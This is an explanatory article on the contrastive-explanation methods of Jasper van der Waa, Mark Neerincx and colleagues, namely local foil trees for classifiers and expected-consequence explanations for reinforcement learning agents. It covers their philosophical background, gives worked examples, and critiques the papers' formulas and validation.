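# Mark Neerincx and Jasper van der Waa on contrastive explanations for machine learning

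## What is a contrastive explanation, and why did these researchers choose it?

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" by giving only what separates the two. What happened is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. In an example from Miller (2017), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the fact is that Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was equally a reason to do that. Miller also asks why she opened the door rather than the window, and why Elizabeth opened it rather than Michael. Each foil needs its own answer, though the fact stays the same.

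Jasper van der Waa, Mark Neerincx and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, Delft University of Technology and Utrecht University applied this kind of question to machine learning in two 2018 papers. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) explains why a program sorted a case into one category rather than another. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) explains why a program that learns by trial and error behaves one way rather than another. Both papers belong to explainable AI (XAI), research that tries to make the outputs and behaviour of AI systems understandable to people, and both borrow an idea that philosophers developed for other purposes.

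### Lipton's difference in causal histories

The philosopher Peter Lipton set out the idea in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). He starts from the causal view that people explain a thing by giving its cause. But everything has many causes. A fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, yet normally only the spark explains it.

Lipton's solution is to examine the question more closely. In the later essay *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A farmer there may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for failing to stock food. They need not disagree, because the farmer is asking why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official is asking why there is one in India rather than in other countries. The drought explains why there is a famine this year, but not why there is one in India if the other countries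 had a drought too.

Under Lipton's Difference Condition, explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser rule, which requires only a cause of P that would not have caused Q, had Q happened. Lewis's example was a trip to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979, which the invitation from Monash explains. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also sent an invitation, the one from Monash would still pass Lewis's test, since it would never have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice. He therefore requires an actual difference between the two histories.

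Lipton acknowledged gaps in this account, and at least two matter for machine learning. The account works well when there are two real cases to compare, such as two patients, one of whom fell ill. A question about a program's output usually concerns one real case and an alternative that never occurred, so the explanation's designer has to construct the missing comparison. Fact and foil also tend to differ in several ways, and the condition does not specify which differences to cite.

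### What people do, and what that leaves unproved

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, brought this philosophy to AI researchers' attention. Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation, and complained that most work in explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Two of Miller's main findings, that people's explanations are contrastive and that they are selective, bear directly on the 2018 methods. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they pick one or two causes from a very long list. In an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon that Miller reports, some participants described robots while others explained why the robots belonged to a certain category. The participants who gave descriptions named more features overall, while those who gave explanations focused on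 the features that distinguished the categories.

Scholars disagree about whether every why-question has an implicit foil. Miller sides with the majority, who think so. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, hold that some questions are only about the fact itself. In their view, a curious person may want the whole causal chain, while people ask for a contrast when something unexpected has happened. This seems right, and it means that contrastive methods are more useful to a user who expected a different output than to one who wants to know how the system works in general.

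The evidence in Miller's review is about people explaining things to people. Miller argues that laypeople will find contrastive explanations from a machine more intuitive and valuable, but that is an inference, and the claim that such explanations lead to better decisions goes a step further. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives some reason for caution. A BDI agent is a program built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and Winikoff's example is one that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including the absence of a colleague who has a coffee machine and a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has two parts, which are that the agent had a card and that it preferred to use that one.

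Winikoff then tested such answers on people and found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive ones and trusted the system more. However, giving an explanation had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. Van der Waa and Neerincx had run their own user experiment in 2021.

### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for another outcome to follow. The standard example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells the applicant that £45,000 would have been enough. The general form is that a system returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned p′ if those variables had had other values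 and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues wanted to give people something to act on, or grounds to contest a decision, without anyone having to disclose how the system works inside.

*Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) points out that writers often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations. Winikoff distinguishes them by the question being asked. A contrastive question asks why something happened rather than an alternative, whereas a counterfactual question asks about a hypothetical that did not happen. Miller makes a related distinction between the foil, which is another outcome, and a counterfactual, which is a situation where the cause is missing. So if the loan applicant asks "why a refusal rather than an offer?", "your income was too low" is already a contrastive answer, even without a figure.

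In practice, the difference between contrastive and counterfactual explanations is small. When a contrastive answer includes thresholds, the user can infer a counterfactual from it, or something close to one. For example, the sample dialogue in the foil tree paper gives the petal and sepal widths that a flower should have to count as the other species.

### The trouble with lists of features

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of several classes, for instance a patient to "flu" or "not flu". The properties it uses, such as symptoms or measurements, are called features. A decision tree is a classifier that applies a branching series of tests to the features ("is the petal wider than 0.8 cm?"), and each branch ends in a leaf that gives the class. People can read a small tree from top to bottom, which they cannot do with a neural network or most other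 classifiers that perform well.

One response is to leave the complicated model alone and fit a simple one to its behaviour around a single case. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, with some of its features removed, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum of features to the results, and copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

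L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, π_x is the weight that a copy gets for its closeness to the case x, L measures how badly g matches f on the weighted copies, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The result is a short list. In the flu example, sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The method is local, because g only has to be right near x, and it is model-agnostic, meaning that it works on any classifier because it needs only the inputs and outputs.

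Ribeiro and colleagues keep the list short by allowing at most K features. They hold K constant and leave other values to future work. An explanation that uses all the features tends to be long, but stopping at the fifth or the tenth is arbitrary. Van der Waa and colleagues address this problem in the foil tree paper. A foil gives a better basis for leaving features out, because the explanation can omit those that play no part in the contrast the user asked about.

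How much a contrast shortens an explanation depends on the foil. Miller has a toy classifier that tells arthropods apart by five features: number of legs, stinger, number of eyes, compound eyes and number of wings. Without a foil, an explanation of the label "beetle" has to go through all five. If the question is "why a beetle rather than a fly?", the explanation needs only the number of eyes, because that is the only difference between the two in Miller's table, where a beetle has two eyes and a fly has five. But beetles and spiders differ in everything except the stinger, which neither has. Miller's answer to "why a beetle rather than a spider?" is that the animal has six legs. That is a good answer, but the contrast removed only one feature, and somebody then chose one of the four remaining differences, so a method that uses foils still needs a rule for choosing among differences.

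A contrastive explanation needs a foil, the alternative the user has in mind, but users often just ask "why?". Human listeners are good at guessing the foil from context and tone. Reading the question as "why P rather than not-P?" doesn't help a machine, because, as Lipton showed, answering that amounts to giving all the causes of P. In *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024) try to guess the foil for home automation. Their program scores each rule by how likely the user was to expect it, using factors such as whether the user wrote the rule and how often it fires, and takes the highest-scoring rule as the foil. Van der Waa and colleagues used a much simpler method, always taking the classifier's second most likely class. They concede that this may not be the contrast the user has in mind.

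The group chose contrastive explanations in its other 2018 paper for the same reason, to keep explanations short. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns from the results of its actions. Each action brings a numerical reward or penalty and moves the agent to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Describing everything that follows from a policy would take too long, so van der Waa and colleagues compare the agent's policy with a second one, built from the user's question, and report where the expected consequences differ.

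### Neerincx, van der Waa and the PeCoX framework

Neerincx works at TNO and in the Interactive Intelligence group at Delft, and much of this research concerns teams in which people and software agents share a task. Van der Waa is a TNO researcher who took a doctorate in the same Delft group. TU Delft's profile page, *Jasper van der Waa*, describes the doctoral topic as getting an AI to generate explanations that help people make better use of it. The dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for human-AI collaboration* (2022), defines, develops and evaluates a core set of explanations for agents that work with people. Contrastive explanations suit this setting because a team member who is surprised by an agent had expected it to do something else, and that expectation is the foil.

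Neerincx and van der Waa show most clearly how the foil fits into their wider programme in *Using Perceptual and Cognitive Explanations for Enhanced Human-Agent Team Performance* (2018), written with Frank Kaptein and Jurriaan van Diggelen. The paper proposes a framework called PeCoX, for "perceptual-cognitive explanation", which divides explaining into three phases: generating an explanation, communicating it, and its reception by the person.

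Explanation generation has two levels. The perceptual level deals with the machine-learned parts of an agent and has two tools. The first, an Intuitive Confidence Measure, uses the model's record on similar earlier cases to estimate how likely an output is to be correct. The second identifies the foil, and the plan was for the agent to learn from users' feedback which foil goes with which input and output. The cognitive level gives the agent's reasons in terms of beliefs, goals and emotions. For example, a support agent that has told someone to eat vegetables every day might explain that it hopes they will take the advice because it wants them to live healthily and believes they eat too few vegetables.

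To communicate explanations, Neerincx and colleagues were building formal vocabularies and reusable dialogue patterns, so that a child with diabetes and the child's doctor could get different explanations of the same prediction. They also had a few early results on how people receive explanations. Adults, more than children, preferred explanations that cited goals over ones that cited beliefs. In an experiment, users understood the confidence measure well enough to spot its weaknesses but did not always prefer it, because they attributed qualities they wanted to rival measures they did not fully understand. This is a problem for judging explanations by asking people which ones they like. The paper reports no user experiment on the foil.

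## How does a local foil tree explain a classifier's output?

A local foil tree is a small decision tree that imitates a classifier around one case. It sorts cases into two groups, the foil class and everything else. The explanation comes from comparing the path that the case takes through the tree with one that leads to the foil.

Van der Waa and colleagues presented the method at a workshop on interpretability in Stockholm in 2018. The paper lists Jasper van der Waa and Marcel Robeer as equal contributors, with Jurriaan van Diggelen, Matthieu Brinkhuis and Mark Neerincx as co-authors. The foil tree is also the core of Robeer's master's thesis at Utrecht University and TNO, *Contrastive Explanation for Machine Learning* (2018). Robeer reviewed 84 existing methods for parts that would suit a contrastive explanation, and used that review to develop the foil tree.

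### The eight steps

1. Take the classifier's output for the case. This is the fact.
2. Settle the foil. The user can name it, or the method can take a default such as the second most likely class.
3. Collect a local data set, either by sampling existing data or by generating new points, for instance from a normal distribution. The classifier labels every point.
4. Train a decision tree on these points to tell the foil class from all other classes. Points that resemble the case count for more, as in LIME.
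5. Find the fact-leaf, which is the leaf where the case ends up.
6. Find a foil-leaf, which is a leaf that predicts the foil. The default is the one with the fewest tests between it and the fact-leaf.
7. Compare the tests on the way to the two leaves, drop the shared ones, and merge any that concern the same feature.
8. Put what remains into words.

The labels in step 3 are the classifier's outputs, not the true answers, so the tree learns the classifier's behaviour, including its mistakes. This also makes the method model-agnostic.

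### A worked example

The Iris data set, a standard exercise in machine learning, has 150 flowers of three species with four measurements each. Suppose a classifier labels a flower with petals 0.2 cm wide as setosa, and the user asks why it isn't versicolor. A tree invented for illustration first tests whether the petal is wider than 0.8 cm. If not, the flower goes to a "not versicolor" leaf. If so, the tree tests whether the petal is wider than 1.7 cm. Flowers above that width go to another "not versicolor" leaf, mostly filled with the third species, virginica, and the rest go to a "versicolor" leaf.

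The flower's fact-leaf covers petals up to 0.8 cm wide. The only foil-leaf covers petals wider than 0.8 cm and up to 1.7 cm. The foil-leaf's two conditions both concern petal width, so the method merges them into the answer that a versicolor would have petals between 0.8 and 1.7 cm wide.

This answer includes the test where the two paths split, but the paper is inconsistent about whether to include it. Step 7 removes every decision node above both leaves, including the test at 0.8 cm. Taken literally, this step leaves only "no wider than 1.7 cm", which is already true of the flower and so explains nothing. Van der Waa and colleagues presumably meant the method they describe in their conclusion, which starts from the lowest common ancestor, the last test that the two paths share, and keeps what holds for the foil-leaf but not for the fact-leaf.

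The example also shows a side effect of training the tree against all other classes at once. The 1.7 cm limit excludes virginica, which the user never mentioned. The limit is correct, since a versicolor must stay below it, but it doesn't help separate setosa from versicolor.

If the user swaps the two classes in the question, the answer changes. "Why versicolor and not setosa?" requires a new tree that recognises setosa, and that tree may need only the test at 0.8 cm, not the one at 1.7 cm. The answer is then that a setosa would have petals no wider than 0.8 cm. Van der Waa and colleagues accept this asymmetry because they treat the foil as the class the user expected and compare everything else with it.

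Their iris example has the direction backwards. In the printed dialogue, the flower is a setosa, and the system answers that a versicolor would need a petal width of at most 0.8 cm and a sepal width above 3.3 cm. But setosa is the species with narrow petals, and it also tends to have wider sepals. The two species were probably swapped between the tree and the text. The documentation of the accompanying software, Robeer (2018), in *Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)*, correctly gives the direction, explaining that the model predicted setosa rather than versicolor because the petal width was at most 0.868 cm and the sepal length at most 6.517 cm.

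### Choosing a foil-leaf

The nearest foil-leaf gives the shortest explanation, but it may cover only a handful of points or misclassify many of them. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore describe a more general search, which treats the tree as a graph with weighted edges and finds the path with the lowest total weight from the fact-leaf to a leaf that predicts the foil. They tested only the version in which every edge has a weight of 1, which finds the nearest leaf.

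Neerincx and van der Waa suggest giving lower weights to edges that lead to more accurate parts of the tree. Suppose one foil-leaf is three edges away but unreliable, and another is four edges away and accurate. If the last edge to the unreliable leaf has a weight of 3 and all other edges have a weight of 1, the route to the unreliable leaf totals 5 and the route to the accurate leaf totals 4, so the search picks the accurate leaf. The explanation may be longer, but it holds for more cases.

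### A chosen foil or any other class

A few months earlier, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) had published a different contrastive method, designed for neural networks, in *Explanations based on the Missing*. It finds what must be present in an input, and what must be absent, for the classification to hold. They call these pertinent positives and pertinent negatives, terms from medicine and criminology. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, the pertinent negative for a 3 is a small horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5.

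To find a pertinent negative, the method searches for a small addition δ to the input x₀ that minimises

c · f(x₀, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

The two middle terms keep the addition small and confined to few features. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce realistic inputs, so the term penalises additions that make the input look unnatural. The term f is

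f = max{ score of the current class − highest score of any other class, −κ }

and it falls as some other class overtakes the current one, until the lead reaches κ. It doesn't matter which class that is. The search decides the foil, whereas a foil tree needs the foil before it can start.

Van der Waa and colleagues stress this difference, which matters to a user with a particular alternative in mind. It mattered less in their experiments, where they also used the model's scores to choose the foil. Dhurandhar and colleagues also have an advantage because they compute f from the network's scores, so their search tests each change on the model it explains. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) objects that explanations of this kind need not correspond to realistic cases, and instead uses the nearest training example with a different label. The autoencoder is meant to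 keep the cases realistic, but Dhurandhar and colleagues used it on only one of their three data sets.

### What the validation measured

Van der Waa and colleagues tested the foil tree on three public data sets, using a random forest, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on each. They counted the conditions in each explanation and measured fidelity, which is how well the tree's output matches the classifier's, and accuracy, which is how well it matches the true labels. They measured both with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect score is 1. The table gives averages over the four classifiers.

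| Data set | Features, as the paper counts them | F1 of the classifiers | Conditions per explanation | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 1.53 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Diabetes | 9 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 0.94 to 1.00 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| All | | | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The foil trees mostly agreed with the classifiers. Their explanations were very short, and each took about a tenth of a second at most.

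Van der Waa and colleagues want to improve on LIME and SHAP, which both score each feature's contribution, but they ran neither method, so their workshop paper does not show whether foil tree explanations are shorter or better. They compare the length of an explanation with the total number of features, although LIME already limits how many features it lists. In Robeer's thesis, foil tree explanations had 1.19 conditions on average, compared with 5.37 for their non-contrastive counterparts. The workshop paper leaves tests with users to future work, while the thesis reports an experiment with 121 participants, who preferred the contrastive explanations.

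The choice of foil also went untested. The diabetes task has only two classes, so there is only one possible foil, and "why this rather than that?" is the same question as "why this?". With more classes, the default foil can be the wrong one. Borg and Bex (2021), also from Utrecht, avoid this problem for systems that reason with explicit arguments in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*. When the user doesn't name a foil, they work it out from the system's record of which arguments conflict, but a classifier has no such record.

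The method sometimes found no explanation because nothing separated fact from foil, which brought the average explanation length down to 0.98 for three of the four diabetes classifiers. The paper does not explain why this happened. The tree may have wrongly put the case itself in the foil class. The fact-leaf would then also be the nearest foil-leaf, with no tests in between.

### The diabetes results

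The diabetes results look too good, because all four classifiers have an F1 score of 1.00 on a task where perfect prediction would be remarkable. The data's documentation, the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases' *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (1990), describes an early algorithm that correctly identified 76% of the people with diabetes and 76% of those without in a test on 192 held-out cases.

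The same documentation lists eight measurements plus the outcome, but van der Waa and colleagues count nine features. Counting the outcome column would give nine, as in mlbench's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, a copy of the data for the programming language R, where the ninth variable is the diabetes test result. If that column was included as an input, the classifiers could have used the test result to predict itself. That would explain the perfect scores and why a single condition was nearly always enough.

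This is an inference that nothing in the paper confirms. The researchers may instead have scored the classifiers on their own training data. That might explain the random forest's score, since a random forest can memorise its examples, but it would hardly explain the score for logistic regression, which has to separate the classes with one straight boundary. The neural network's explanations averaged 1.66 conditions, which fits the inference less well. Three of the heart disease classifiers also scored 1.00, which the feature count does not help explain.

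Leaving out the diabetes results hardly changes the averages, which become 1.43 conditions, a fidelity of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.91. However, these averages come from two small data sets, with 150 and 297 cases.

### Why the model's output might not change

A condition from a foil tree describes the tree, which only approximates the classifier. In the invented example, the tree would classify the same flower with petals 0.9 cm wide as versicolor, but the classifier could well still classify it as setosa, contrary to what a user might conclude from the condition. Setosa petals are short as well as narrow, and the classifier may use both measurements. The tree does not use petal length because length and width went together in its training data, which contained nothing like a flower with wider but still very short petals.

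Robeer overlooks this in the documentation by writing that, with both measurements above their thresholds, "the black-box classifier would have changed the outcome". A tree with high average fidelity may still be wrong about the altered case, which lies near the boundary between classes, where a small error in the tree matters most. As State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) point out in *REASONX*, an explanation taken from a substitute tree is model-agnostic only if the tree's fidelity is high enough.

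Guidotti, in *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them*, calls a counterfactual valid if it actually changes the classifier's output, and describes a tree-based method that runs each altered case through the original classifier before showing it. The local foil tree's eight steps include no such check, though it would be simple to add, and van der Waa and colleagues did not measure how often their explanations would pass it. *Why this and not that?* (2025), which draws partly on Lipton, instead guarantees validity by defining an explanation as the smallest set of conditions from which the fact follows logically, together with replacements from which the foil follows. This requirement is much stronger, but it works only for classifiers that can be written in logic.

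### Software and a privacy-preserving version

Robeer released the foil tree as an open-source Python package. Besides the paper's method of choosing the foil-leaf, the package can pick the leaf with the most samples of the foil class, the most informative leaf, or a random one. It also handles numerical predictions, where the foil is "higher" or "lower", as in "why is this student's predicted grade 6.5 rather than higher?".

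*Tribe or Not?* (2023), which presents a visual tool for examining differences between groups, also compares a fact-leaf with the closest foil-leaf to explain why a classifier assigned a tweet to one group. It then adds a similar, correctly classified tweet from the other group, so the user sees a real example as well as a threshold.

*Privacy-Preserving Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (Veugen, Kamphorst and Marcus, 2022) presents the most substantial extension, which keeps both the model and its training data secret. Hospitals or banks, for example, may want to train a model on their combined records without showing them to one another, and the finished model can leak information about the people in those records. The method uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties each hold a share of the data that looks meaningless on its own, and calculate on the shares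 together.

The parties first compute the mean and variance of each feature and generate artificial cases around the user's own. The hidden model classifies these cases, and its answers stay split into shares while the parties train the tree. Only the user sees the explanation's conditions and an artificial example of the foil class. Veugen and colleagues include the test where the paths through the tree diverge, but leave out any condition that the case already meets. For the invented iris flower, the explanation would be just "wider than 0.8 cm", which is shorter but omits the upper limit.

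The scheme still reveals the user's data, the means and variances, and the shape of the tree to the parties, and it assumes that they all follow the protocol. With three parties and 50 artificial cases based on the Iris data, the whole procedure took up to about half a minute, not counting the hidden model's computation. The ordinary foil tree took about a hundredth of a second, but half a minute is probably acceptable for explaining a single decision.

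### The foil tree in later surveys

Surveys treat the foil tree as one method among many. In *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods*, Stepin, Alonso and colleagues (2021) systematically reviewed the field and examined how far its algorithms are based on theories of explanation. In a doctoral thesis, Stepin (2023) notes that the theories mostly concern causes while many of the algorithms do not, and that the methods often can't be compared directly because they are evaluated differently.

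In a survey, Guidotti lists the foil tree as one of five methods based on decision trees and says it works much like LORE, which Guidotti helped develop. LORE also trains a tree around one case, but it generates its data with a genetic algorithm and returns a rule for the actual output plus a set of rules for other outputs. Guidotti's table has no link to code for the foil tree, although Robeer's package is public. The survey's benchmark doesn't include the method.

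More recent work tends to cite LORE for this idea. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) presents LORE as the method that gets rules from a local tree. State and colleagues compare their tool with sixteen others, including LORE but not the foil tree. State's co-authors work at the University of Pisa, as does Guidotti, which may be part of the reason.

Robeer later did doctoral research at the Dutch police's AI lab and wrote the thesis *Beyond Trust: A Causal Approach to Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*. In Utrecht University's *An AI toolkit for uncovering hidden biases in police algorithms*, Robeer objects that explainable AI often shows which correlations exist but not why. The criticism applies to the foil tree because it picks whatever features best separate the classes in its sample. A "what-if machine" from the doctoral work generates realistic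 variants of a text, such as a threat with and without capital letters, and tests whether the police system itself reaches a different conclusion.

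## How can a reinforcement learning agent explain itself by expected consequences?

A reinforcement learning agent can explain its behaviour by comparing the likely consequences of its own policy with those of the user's alternative. Van der Waa and colleagues proposed this in their other 2018 paper. They began with the complaint that explanations show correlations but not reasons, and Robeer later made a similar one.

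Van der Waa and colleagues criticize a method that Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah published in 2017. The method describes an agent's situation with yes-or-no statements, each with its own classifier. A user can ask "when do you do this?", and the program collects the states in which the agent takes that action, condenses them into a short logical formula and puts the formula into words (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Van der Waa and colleagues object that larger problems produce too many combinations of statements and actions to follow. They also object that the answers cover what the agent does in which situations, but not why, because they leave out the rewards and the results of the actions.

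### From states and rewards to concepts and outcomes

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision problem, ⟨S, A, R, T, λ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. R gives the reward for taking an action in a state, and T gives the probability of each possible next state. The discount factor λ makes later rewards count for less, so with λ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

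Many agents learn a state-action value Q(s, a), the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. They pick the action with the highest value. But telling a user that "up" is worth 40 and "right" is worth 10 doesn't help them much.

In the paper's example, the agent has to cross a grid from the bottom left to a goal at the top right. The grid contains a forest, traps and a monster that approaches once the agent enters its area. Every step carries a small penalty, and a step into the forest carries a slightly larger one. Landing in a trap or next to the monster ends the run with a large penalty.

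Van der Waa and colleagues add two translations to the decision problem. The function **k** turns a state into concepts, such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest", using one classifier per concept, as Hayes and Shah do. The function **t** predicts the outcomes of an action, such as "at the goal" or "next to the monster", and designers can mark each outcome as good or bad. The agent still learns from the original states and rewards, so the translations don't change its behaviour and can be used with any learning algorithm.

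The paper defines **t** on concepts but later applies it to full states. Full states are the better choice because the concept "next to the forest" doesn't specify which side the forest is on, so it can't be used to tell whether "up" leads into it.

### Building a foil policy

The user in the example asks why the agent moves up and then right, instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then up. The agent's learned policy is the fact. To build the foil policy, the method adds a bonus to the actions in the user's question:

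Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t contains the learned values and Q_I the user's preferences. Here Q_I favours "right" until **k** detects a wall on the right, and "up" after that. The bonus Q_I gives the user's action should be large enough to raise its combined value above that of the learned action. The agent then chooses from the combined values Q_f in its usual way.

The bonus fades as the simulated agent gets further from the state s_t in which the user asked the question. Its weight is

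w(s_i, s_t) = exp(−(d(s_i, s_t)/σ)²)

where d is the distance and σ controls how quickly the bonus fades. For an invented example, suppose that "up" is worth 40 and "right" is worth 10 all along the bottom row, that the bonus for "right" starts at 60, and that σ is 4 tiles.

| Tiles from the start | Weight | Bonus for "right" | Combined value of "right" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60 | 70 | right |
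| 2 | 0.78 | 47 | 57 | right |
| 4 | 0.37 | 22 | 32 | up |
| 8 | 0.02 | 1 | 11 | up |

The agent moves right four times and then goes back to its learned policy. If the bonus started at 33, the agent would move right only twice. Van der Waa and colleagues present σ as setting how many states the foil covers, but the size of the bonus also affects that number. If the foil ends before the agent reaches the wall, the simulation doesn't test the route that the user asked about.

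Van der Waa and colleagues wanted to simulate how the agent would really behave, so they kept its own way of choosing actions, even though it would have been simpler to make it carry out the user's actions exactly. A foil policy can also depart from the user's request if that allows more of the requested actions later. For instance, it could step around a trap and then continue to the right. A second discount factor, λ_f, controls how far ahead the agent looks for such opportunities.

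However, a detour like this can hide the answer. If the agent doesn't go right because of the trap, the user needs to see the agent land in it.

### From two simulations to an answer

The method uses T to simulate both policies for n steps from the current state. The simplest version always takes the most probable next state, which gives one trajectory per policy. The method then translates each trajectory into a path of concepts and outcomes.

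Suppose, again with invented outcomes, that the learned route goes through the forest to the goal, while the foil route goes through the forest and ends next to the monster. The relative complement, Path(s_t, π_t) \ Path(s_t, π_f), contains only the outcomes unique to the learned route, here "at the goal". The symmetric difference also contains those unique to the foil route, so it adds "next to the monster". Both omit the forest because it is on both routes. With the symmetric difference, the agent can explain that going up first leads to the goal, whereas going right first would lead to the monster. Van der Waa and colleagues offer both versions, but the symmetric difference seems the better default because it includes the monster.

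Treating the paths as sets loses information about how often something happens, so a route with one forest tile looks the same as a route with ten. Each element of these sets is also a pair of a situation and an outcome. If the definition is taken literally, the forest cancels out only if the agent enters it in the same kind of situation on both routes. Comparing the outcomes separately from the situations would avoid this.

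Using only the most probable trajectory can also conceal risk. If an agent has a 10% chance of slipping into a trap at each of five steps, it will end up in a trap 41% of the time, but the most probable next state is never a trap. The explanation would then omit the danger that makes the agent avoid the route. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a Markov chain could cover the less likely trajectories too, but they don't work out how to compare two such chains.

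All of this requires a good transition model. If the designers don't have T, they can train a separate model to predict the next state, but its errors accumulate. A model that is right 95% of the time at each step gets twelve steps in a row right only 54% of the time. The foil probably makes this worse, because it takes the agent to states that a well-trained agent avoids, where there may be little data.

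Many reinforcement learning agents also choose actions without a transition model. For these agents, the simulated consequences come from a model the agent did not use to decide, so they may differ from the consequences reflected in the agent's values. The foil tree has a similar problem because it describes a substitute for the classifier.

Designers also have to choose the concepts, and nothing outside their list can appear in an explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues worry about how much computation the method needs, because it has to simulate several policies in what may be a very large state space. They left tests on complex benchmarks to future work.

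### Errors in the reward formula

The formula that produces the bonus doesn't do what the text requires. As printed, the reward for taking the user's action a_f instead of the learned action a_t is

R_I(s_i, a_f) = (λ_f/λ) · w(s_i, s_t) · [R(s_i, a_f) − R(s_i, a_t)] · (1 + ε)

where ε is a positive number that tips the balance towards the user's action. Suppose that "right" leads into the forest and earns −3, while "up" earns −1. At the starting state w is 1, and with λ_f = λ and ε = 0.1 the result is (−3 + 1) × 1.1 = −2.2. This penalises the action that the formula is meant to favour. Swapping the two rewards gives +2.2, which raises "right" from −3 to −0.8, just above "up". Van der Waa and colleagues presumably meant this, since they describe the term as the amount that a_f needs in order to be preferred.

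Correcting the sign is not enough, because the formula compares immediate rewards while the agent chooses by long-run value. If "up" and "right" both lead to ordinary tiles, they bring the same immediate reward and the bonus is zero. But later rewards may give "up" a value of 40 and "right" a value of 10, so "right" needs a bonus of more than 30. Adding up the rewards over several steps doesn't help if each is zero, and otherwise the total may still be too small. It would be better to base the bonus on the difference in learned values, Q_t(s, a_t) − Q_t(s, a_f). With ε = 0.1, that would give "right" a bonus of 33.

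The ratio λ_f/λ is also a problem. Van der Waa and colleagues say that setting λ_f to 0 forces the agent to take the user's action for as long as it stays near the start. In the formula, however, this makes the whole reward zero, so the foil policy is the same as the learned one. These problems may only be slips in the write-up, but the paper reports no computational results that would show whether a working program avoided them.

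### The pilot survey

Van der Waa and colleagues ran an online pilot survey in which 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for the grid world and chose the one in each pair that better helped them understand the agent's behaviour. The examples differed in whether they explained only the next action or the whole policy, and in whether they gave all the consequences or only the contrast with the second-best action or policy. Participants then indicated which properties had guided their choices. They tended to prefer explanations that addressed the policy and gave ample information.

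The survey measured which explanations people preferred but didn't test their understanding, since nobody had to predict what the agent would do next. It also covered only one simple task. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that people may have found explanations of a single action trivial, because the best move was usually obvious.

They don't report whether people preferred the contrastive examples to the complete ones. The preference for ample information isn't encouraging for a method that uses contrast to keep explanations short. Because the contrastive examples only compared the learned option with the second-best one, the survey didn't test answers to the participants' own questions.

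### How surveys classify the method

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning often include the method but classify it differently. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sort thirteen methods and list this one as both global (explaining an agent's behaviour as a whole) and local (explaining particular decisions). Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, class it as local. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers, puts it in a group of thirteen that explain a sequence of behaviour. This last classification seems the best fit, because the foil normally lasts for several steps and then fades.

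Puiutta and Veith praise the method as one of only three in their review that offer contrastive explanations and evaluate them with users. They also cite the pilot as evidence that people favour explanations of an agent's overall behaviour, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one small grid. Krajna and colleagues say the pilot's findings led to the method, although the pilot was meant to compare explanations of the kind the method could produce.

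Krajna and colleagues mainly criticise the method for requiring users to already have an opinion about what the agent should have done, and for giving meaningless answers to bad questions. This is fair, and it applies to any method that relies on the user for the foil. They also group the method with Hayes and Shah's under "explanation in terms of consequences", which is odd because van der Waa and colleagues criticised Hayes and Shah's method for leaving consequences out.

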